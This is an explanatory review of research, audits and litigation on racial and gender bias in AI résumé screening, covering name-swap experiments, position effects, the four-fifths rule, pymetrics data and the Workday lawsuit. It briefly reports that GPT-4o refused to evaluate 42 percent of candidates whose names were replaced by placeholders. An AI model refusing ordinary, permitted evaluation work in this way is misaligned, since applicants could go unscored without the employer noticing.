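Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, so a gap between the two versions could have several causes. The researchers had used separate, artificial data to find the pattern in each model's internal numbers that distinguished Black from white candidates. When they removed that pattern, the gap between the colleges shrank significantly. If prestige alone had caused the gap, removing information about race should have made little difference, unless the pattern also carried information about prestige.

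## How much do the form of the question and the order of candidates matter?

A model's ranking can also depend on factors unrelated to the candidates, such as whether it scores résumés separately or chooses between them, and which résumé comes first in the prompt. Sceptics argue that some reported biases come from these details of the test. If a model favours women when it chooses between two résumés but not when it scores them separately, neither result shows a stable preference that would hold for every employer.

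*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on distributing charitable aid. The models favoured minorities when they rated claimants individually, but penalised some groups when they ranked claimants side by side. The biases were small overall, though several times larger in disguised tests than in obvious ones. Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why audits find opposite biases, even in the same models.

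### Choosing between two résumés and scoring each one

Rozado's two-CV experiment gives the clearest sign that format matters in hiring. He had language models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each of 22 models then read a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and picked the better candidate. He swapped the names and asked again in a new conversation, so each CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and each sex came first once. About 0.4 percent of the 30,800 decisions were unusable.

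The models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. This preference was statistically significant for every model, and for every profession except carpentry. It tended to be stronger in professions with more women, as the occupation view predicts, but the models did not favour men in any profession. When a line stating the candidate's gender accompanied the name, they picked the woman 58.9 percent of the time.

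A model that chose based only on the CVs would pick the same CV in both rounds, giving each sex one win. The 56.9 percent therefore means that the woman won both rounds in about 14 more pairs per 100 than the man did.

Rozado also had the models score each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary). If the models had always picked the CV they scored higher, a difference of that size would have led them to choose women about 53 percent of the time. The models favored women clearly more when choosing between CVs side by side than when scoring them separately.

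He adds that the difference in scores was not significant for any single model, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The overall *t* statistic, which compares a difference with its margin of error, was 16.14. If the tests used the same pairs, at least one of the 22 models must have had a *t* of about 3.4 or more, which would be significant even after correction. Men's and women's scores were nearly equal on average, but some models probably scored women higher.

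The gap could have grown for either of two reasons. Whole-number scores may be too coarse to show a small preference that a forced choice reveals, as in the earlier example of candidates valued at 7.1 and 7.0. Or putting a man and a woman side by side may make gender more prominent and create a preference that wasn't there. Rozado expected comparisons to expose hidden bias, but his results fit both explanations. Repeating the separate scoring on a finer scale would help distinguish them, because a hidden preference should then become visible.

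Yes-or-no answers can hide differences between résumés that scores reveal. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they added three preferred qualifications instead, it rose to 81.2. But when the model had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.

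Small changes in labelling can matter too. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models picked A 52.3 percent of the time. They were responding to the letter, because the gap between men and women disappeared when he alternated which sex got which label. Without that check, an auditor might have concluded that the models could still detect gender and now preferred men. In another test, adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a candidate's name raised that candidate's share of the choices to 53.0 percent.

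### A model that always picks the first candidate

Order mattered more than gender in the same experiment. The models picked the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time. The position effect was significant in 21 of the 22 models, and the remaining one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, picked the second candidate more often.

Candidate order can distort an audit. Suppose a model always picks the first candidate, and an auditor gives it 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman.

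| How the auditor orders the pairs | Women picked | Men picked | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman first in all 100 | 100 | 0 | Extreme bias against men |
| Woman first in 70, man first in 30 | 70 | 30 | Strong bias against men |
| Woman first in 50, man first in 50 | 50 | 50 | No gender bias |

The model behaves the same way in all three audits, but only balancing the order shows that it has no gender preference. It is still very bad at choosing candidates, which the auditor would discover by also counting how often the first candidate wins.

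Balancing the order prevents a false gender gap, but the position effect can still make a real one look smaller. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which studies whether models prefer text written by other models, gives an example. Suppose a model automatically picks the first item 80 percent of the time, and in the other 20 percent of cases picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten. With balanced order, the automatic choices split evenly, so the AI-written text wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90, or 58 percent of the time. The model's preference looks weak, even though it is strong when the model compares the texts.

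By the same arithmetic, Rozado's averages are consistent with models that pick the first candidate automatically 27 percent of the time and otherwise pick the woman about 59 percent of the time. Because he balanced the order of candidates, position effects can't have produced the preference for women, but they may have made it look smaller.

Position effects can also favour later candidates. All four models tested by Roy and colleagues picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. The researchers infer that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

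*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a more charitable explanation of position effects. A model that has to choose between two options it rates equally may indicate indifference by answering "A" every time. Treating such cases as 50–50 predicted the models' other choices better than counting each answer as a real preference, and position effects became rarer in larger models. Indifference could explain much of the effect in Rozado's experiment, where the CVs were closely matched. It doesn't explain why order so strongly affected the models Roy and colleagues tested when one résumé was stronger, unless the models failed to detect the difference.

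### Promotions and layoffs

If models simply favour women, they should pick women more often for promotion and less often for dismissal. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested this with 20 models. Twelve scenarios involved something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and twelve involved something unpleasant, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. The models made about 24,000 decisions of each kind. He again swapped the labels between the two candidates' files.

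| | Women picked | Men picked |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable decisions | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Favourable decisions, gender shown only by name | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Unfavourable decisions | 48.7% | 51.3% |

If the models had preferred women equally strongly in favourable and unfavourable decisions, women would have received 43.6 percent of the unfavourable ones. Their actual share was much closer to half. One possible explanation is that the models tend both to treat women better and to name the woman whatever the question. These tendencies would add up for promotions and partly cancel out for layoffs. Effects of about 4 percentage points for favourable treatment and 2.5 for naming women would match the observed shares. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

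The position effect followed a similar pattern. The models chose the first candidate in 57.2 percent of the favourable decisions about men and women, but the effect was weak or absent in the unfavourable ones. The models may therefore rate the first candidate more favourably, since a habit of simply repeating the first name should have appeared in both kinds of decision.

Ethnicity mattered much less. In favourable decisions, most models showed no significant difference between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. White candidates did very slightly worse when all the models' decisions were combined, but this difference disappeared when only the names signalled ethnicity. Unfavourable decisions showed no significant differences.

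### Does the format reverse the bias?

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether Lukk's reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. Besides the rankings described earlier, they had their five models rate applications from 1 to 5 and give each a yes or no, for a total of 40,726 requests.

They found no reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in every format and field, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the advantage Lukk reported. The ranking showed no detectable penalty for Black names.

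Their direct test for a reversal in hiring was so imprecise that it could have missed one as large as Lukk found. Their larger run of disguised rankings ruled out a hiring penalty that big. But the models could declare ties, so a reversal might still occur when a model has to put everyone in strict order.

Roy and colleagues cite this work as showing that ties and order preferences rival demographic effects. The original partly supports the claim about order. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the difference between the two was within the margin of error, so the order effect may not be larger. The order effect is also small, at about one place in every nine rankings, and the demographic effects it is compared with were too small to detect reliably.

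The claim about ties is harder to defend. When a model ties all four applications, the test produces no estimate of bias, so we have nothing to compare with a demographic effect. The ties show that one common kind of audit may not measure these models' preferences at all.

The preference for women that Rozado found didn't appear in this experiment either. This could be because the models were newer, because they could declare ties, or because the disguised rankings contained applications of clearly different quality. Giving the same models the same résumés, with and without the option of a tie, would show how much of the preference depends on forcing a choice.

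### Telling a model to be fair

Experiments suggest that employers are unlikely to remove bias by adding a sentence to the prompt, even though wording and format can change a model's decisions.

Gerszberg and colleagues gave seven older models 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and varied the names or pronouns. They tried asking the model to explain its answer, telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, and doing both. Neither instruction reduced bias consistently, and sometimes the gap seems to have grown. When names signalled gender, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions differed between men and women with a p-value of 0.012 (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance). With the diversity instruction, the p-value fell below one in a billion billion.

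The experiment's measure of bias is weak because it is essentially one minus the p-value. Any clearly significant gap scores close to 1, so the measure can't distinguish an instruction that halves a large gap from one that does nothing. The experiment shows that the instructions didn't reliably eliminate bias, but gives a poor idea of how much they reduced it.

Asking the models for reasons also reduced hiring, by 15 percent when names signalled gender and by 26 percent when pronouns did. Among prompts that already included the diversity statement, the reductions were 40 percent with names and 34 percent with pronouns. An employer that asks for reasons to make decisions more transparent might unintentionally reject many more people.

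In their experiment with Japanese résumés, Hoffstedde and colleagues used a more direct instruction, telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They made 43,200 requests, with two jobs per résumé, 24 names and three versions of the prompt. Women's average advantage was 0.16 points out of 10 without the instruction and 0.14 with it. The change was not significant, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points, which is less than half the gap. Llama 3.3 70B's preference for women was significant only with the instruction.

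Another wording might work better, but the Bocconi researchers also found that asking for neutrality changed little, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps even though all their prompts told the models not to discriminate.

In the third version of the prompt, Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each name with a placeholder. This was bound to remove most of the gap, and it removed almost all of it, because the name was the only difference between the men's and women's prompts. Real résumés would still contain proxies for gender, such as hobbies and wording. The placeholder also unexpectedly caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42 percent of the candidates whose names were hidden. Unless an employer noticed these refusals, some applicants might never receive a score.

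### Treating equals equally and recognising the better candidate

A model that chose candidates at random would have no racial or gender bias and would pass every test in this section, but it would be useless. Webster therefore wants auditors to check a model's competence as well as its bias.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested the effects of both question form and candidate order. They generated résumés that met the requirements of real job advertisements, then made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications, so that the better candidate had all of the other's qualifications and more. For equally qualified pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications and added signals of race and gender.

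Here, a model's criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which it picks the better candidate. Its discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picks the better candidate | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
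| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Gemma is good at identifying the better candidate, but it usually picks one even when neither is better. Llama 3.3 70B treats equally qualified candidates equally, partly because it calls so many candidates equal. When one candidate was better, 94 percent of its mistakes across all the jobs were failures to choose either one. Llama would therefore look much better than Gemma in an audit that measured only bias, and much worse in one that measured only accuracy.

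The models were less accurate when the candidates differed by only one qualification. In those cases, GPT-5 picked the better candidate 83 percent of the time when Claude had written the résumés and 90 percent when Gemini had. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 50 and 59 percent. Accuracy also fell by an average of 9 points on real résumés from Reddit. The researchers didn't measure how anyone performed at work, so these scores measure only how well a model can compare a résumé with a job advertisement.

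When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce bias may have led demographic signals to override qualifications. But when one candidate was better, the models' mistakes favoured each race and gender at similar rates, so the preference seems mainly to break ties rather than override qualifications. If so, it would matter most to employers with many nearly identical applicants, and Rozado's closely matched CVs would show close to its full effect.

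### What a sound test needs

Two candidates can appear in two orders, and four can appear in 24. Roy and colleagues ran all 24, but running every order quickly becomes impractical for longer lists. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) takes fewer runs and still puts each candidate in each place once. The auditor should report the position effect alongside the demographic gaps. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), reordering the same candidates markedly changed how likely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were to pick a particular one.

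Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions and at first seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names. But their schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points. Auditors who try several prompts should use the same applications for each, because they could otherwise easily mistake a difference between résumés for a difference between prompts.

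In *FAIRE*, scoring and ranking gave opposite results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored résumés with women's names slightly higher on average than those with men's names (4.27 versus 4.21), but when it ranked a man's résumé against a woman's, it put the man's first about 89 percent of the time. The description of the ranking test doesn't mention alternating the order of the résumés, so the apparent preference for men could be an effect of the order in which they were presented. The two résumés also came from different originals, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

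An auditor can test an analysis by adding a known penalty to one group's results and checking whether the analysis detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 standard deviations to their triage rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48. It couldn't reliably distinguish added gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, so a finding of no bias in those rankings is only weak evidence against gaps that small.

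A model set to give its most likely answer doesn't always give the same score to the same prompt. After Hoffstedde and colleagues removed the names, the men's and women's prompts were identical, but 17 percent of the pairs still received different scores. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the gender gap they were trying to measure. Averaging 20 runs of each pair would reduce this noise to about 0.13 points. But an auditor with a limited budget should repeat only enough prompts to measure the noise, and spend the rest on new résumés, names and jobs.

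## Do the experiments tell us what happens in real hiring?

In a paired test, only the name differs, whereas real applicants also differ in education, experience, how they word their applications and which jobs they apply for. These differences may affect a model's rankings far more than a name does. Employers usually buy a product built around a model, and a recruiter may look at its output before rejecting anyone.

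A product can behave differently from the model inside it. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group set up ten identical job listings and sent each one the same CV from a different test candidate. Both platforms gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also preferred generic CVs written by ChatGPT to human-written ones, although the ChatGPT CVs named no employers or universities.

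Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, but Privacy International couldn't tell how much of the work Talenteria's own software did. An audit of ChatGPT therefore wouldn't show how Talenteria treats applicants. Privacy International's investigation provides evidence about reliability, but it can't show racial or gender bias because it didn't vary race or gender.

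### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Real applicants rarely come in pairs that differ only in gender or race, so researchers compare groups' selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, they divide each group's rate by the highest rate, and a ratio under 0.80 raises concern about adverse impact.

If 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants advance, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.70, which fails. The rate for Black applicants would have to be at least 24 percent to pass.

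With few applicants, a low ratio can easily arise by chance, so auditors often test for statistical significance too. A common test is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5 percent level. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 30 and 21 percent give a *z* of 1.46, so the difference could well be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the same rates give a *z* of 2.06, which is significant.

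Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that an employer treated equal applicants unequally. Suppose a hospital advances all applicants with a nursing licence and only those applicants, and 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants have one. The hospital fails the rule, even though it treats all licensed applicants the same. In American law, adverse impact can justify an investigation and count as evidence, but the hiring practice may still be legal.

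Software can also pass a name-swap test and still fail the rule, for example by marking down one group through proxies. The ratio compares how often each group is selected, while the paired test shows whether a particular signal changed the result.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real screening decisions. It covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

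Pymetrics assessed applicants through online games, without using language models or reading résumés. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, about 58 percent of them. Training on current staff could easily carry over an employer's past bias, but pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

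When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, every group passed the four-fifths rule.

| Group | Recommended | Ratio to white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When the researchers did that, they found adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants for many positions. The table counts only positions where the low ratio was also statistically significant after a correction for running many tests.

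| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mixes up two of these rows. It reports that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants applied to such positions, but those figures are shares of applications, not applicants. It also says that the tools increase racial bias. The data can't show an increase because they don't include how human screeners would have judged the same people.

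Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the affected positions and received 11,513 fewer recommendations than they would have at the most selected group's rate, an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

Pooling can hide such gaps when opposite ones cancel out, as gender gaps can across occupations, but it can also hide a large gap when nothing cancels. If the affected positions had a 29-point gap and the others had none, the average gap across all of the Black applicants' applications would be about 7.4 points, because three quarters of those applications went to the other positions. If the other group's rate were 58.3 percent, the ratio would be 0.87, which passes comfortably.

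The data have two main weaknesses. Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the counts of affected applications are probably too low, and the percentages could be too high or too low if the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in suitability or, just as well, games that have little to do with the job.

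The percentages don't apply to language models, which are given different material and were trained on different data, but the lesson about pooling does because it is arithmetic. The study also shows that hiding names, or even the whole résumé, doesn't guarantee similar selection rates.

Language models may also reject the same people repeatedly, though to a lesser extent than pymetrics did. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 percent got no recommendation. Pymetrics turned down about 42 percent of applications, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3 percent of these people would have been rejected all four times. The gap arose partly because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them when that person applied to other employers. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, where employers used a mix of methods, the rejections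 looked independent. Bone and colleagues found that language models often reject the same candidates, so if many employers adopted the same few models, a small bias could keep an applicant from getting several jobs instead of one.

### Language models on real résumés

The closest evidence on language models and real applicants is a vendor's test of its own product. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, the screening model sold by their employer, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, mostly from candidates who had stated their race, gender or both.

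The researchers removed names and contact details from the résumés and had each model score each candidate's fit for the job. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. To measure accuracy, they checked whether the scores predicted who had got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a model scores a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.50.

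| Model | Accuracy | Lowest gender ratio | Lowest race ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Eight of the nine language models fell below 0.80 on race, and none did on gender.

The comparison may favour Match Score for reasons unrelated to quality. The data came from Eightfold's own bias audit. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when deciding whom to interview, Match Score was partly predicting decisions it had influenced. Anzenberg and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A fairer comparison would use applicants whom Eightfold's software had never rated.

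The low race ratios are also easy to misread as a preference for white applicants over Black ones. These are the selection rates for five of the seven groups:

| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 59.3% | 46.2% |

Both models selected Asian candidates most often. GPT-4o selected Native American candidates at 0.77 times the rate of Asian candidates, with a margin of error of 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.80. It selected Black candidates at 96 percent of the rate for white candidates, and Llama 4 Maverick did so at 94 percent.

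Those gaps of about 3 points run in the opposite direction from those in most of the name experiments on newer models. The results don't necessarily conflict, because here the models never saw a name. The models could have reacted to proxies, or the candidates could have differed in how well they fitted the jobs. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias within the language models, but they don't report how often each group succeeded, which would be a first step towards separating these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to Match Score, because if the groups differed in fit, a ratio near 1 wouldn't by itself show that it treated equally suitable candidates equally.

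The measured gap between groups also depends on the cutoff. Selecting everyone at or above the median lets through more than half of the candidates, and most employers can't interview that many. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If 60 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, about 52 percent of the other group do, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.87. If the cutoff rises so that only 10 percent of the higher-scoring group pass, about 7 percent of the other group do, and the ratio drops to 0.69. A model can therefore pass an audit but fail at the stricter cutoff an employer uses.

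### When a person makes the final choice

Many employers have a person review the software's recommendations. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from bias only if reviewers notice the bias and correct it.

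In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each scenario had a job description and five résumés. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, of whom two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview.

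Participants made their first choice without help and then saw simulated AI recommendations in three more scenarios. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured the white candidates | People picked both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
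| Even-handed | 50%, by design | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white men | 0% | 9% |

People followed the recommendations closely in both directions. They also followed them for low-paid jobs, though somewhat less closely when the bias was extreme.

Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose two from one group and one from the other. The 90 percent figure is how often the group with two picks was white, not the share of selected people who were white. With extreme bias towards white men, each white candidate had about a 95 percent chance of an interview, and each qualified candidate from the other group had about 55 percent. The ratio is 0.58, far below four fifths. Moderate bias gives 87.5 and 62.5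 percent, a ratio of 0.71.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI's advice because the qualified candidates were equally good. Participants who followed it didn't have to pass over anyone better, and a reasonable person might use a recommendation to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers often don't correct bias between equally good candidates, but not that they would reject a clearly stronger candidate on the AI's advice. Participants did reject the unqualified candidate in most trials, but the AI never recommended him.

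Participants saw only three sets of recommendations, which makes a pattern hard to spot. A recruiter who reads hundreds might notice one, or might stop checking. Few participants were professional recruiters, and all the candidates were men. Doubting the recommendations didn't reliably stop them from influencing participants. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when extreme bias matched racial stereotypes about status, but shifted by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes.

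The moderate bias in this experiment was also far stronger than the gaps of 0 to 3 points that Gao and colleagues found between Black and white names. Reviewers who followed a model like GPT-5.4-mini would pick up almost no racial gap from it. But reviewers would probably follow a preference for Black candidates as readily as one for white candidates, so employers can't rely on human review to cancel a reversed bias either.

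A much larger field study found benefits from using AI in hiring, but the AI didn't evaluate the candidates. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes how Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruiting firm on 70,000 applications for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, people evaluated the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

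Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer and 17 percent more likely to be in the job 30 days later. In a survey about how they felt they had been treated, they also reported gender discrimination half as often, but this doesn't show whether men and women received offers at more equal rates. The AI asked the questions but didn't rank applicants, so the study doesn't show whether language models judge applicants fairly. It does suggest that an employer could use AI to gather better information and leave the judging to people, whose biases would still matter.

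### The Workday case

A federal lawsuit in San Francisco, Mobley v. Workday, may produce evidence about software that thousands of employers use, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The case concerns Workday's screening tools in general, not language models specifically.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools and that every employer rejected him, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), whose report *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* draws on Reuters. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

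Judge Rita Lin's rulings have mostly decided which claims can proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that the company acted as the employers' agent. A vendor may therefore be held responsible for its software even if the employer makes the final decision.

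In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she denied Workday an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age.

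The two sides are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the judge provisionally allowed as a collective action in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed both in filings of 10 November, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate selection rates by age from those data.

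Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence either way, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. Comparing how often each group advanced with the features on and off would be much more informative. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

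Private lawsuits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

### What audit laws let outsiders see

Wilson and Caliskan noted in 2025 that few laws require employers to audit AI hiring tools. The best-known is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit and a public summary of the results. The summary gives selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by race and sex. It doesn't include the applications, the model or the employer's instructions to the model, so outsiders can't run a paired test or check whether a low ratio has a legitimate explanation.

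The published ratio can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them all. Pymetrics' pooled ratio of 0.90 would look reassuring in such a summary, although a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Employers also have discretion over whether the law covers them, so an employer without a published audit may still use such software.

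Bommasani and colleagues could look at individual positions only because pymetrics volunteered its data and agreed not to edit or veto the research. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data on these terms, so they suggest that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.
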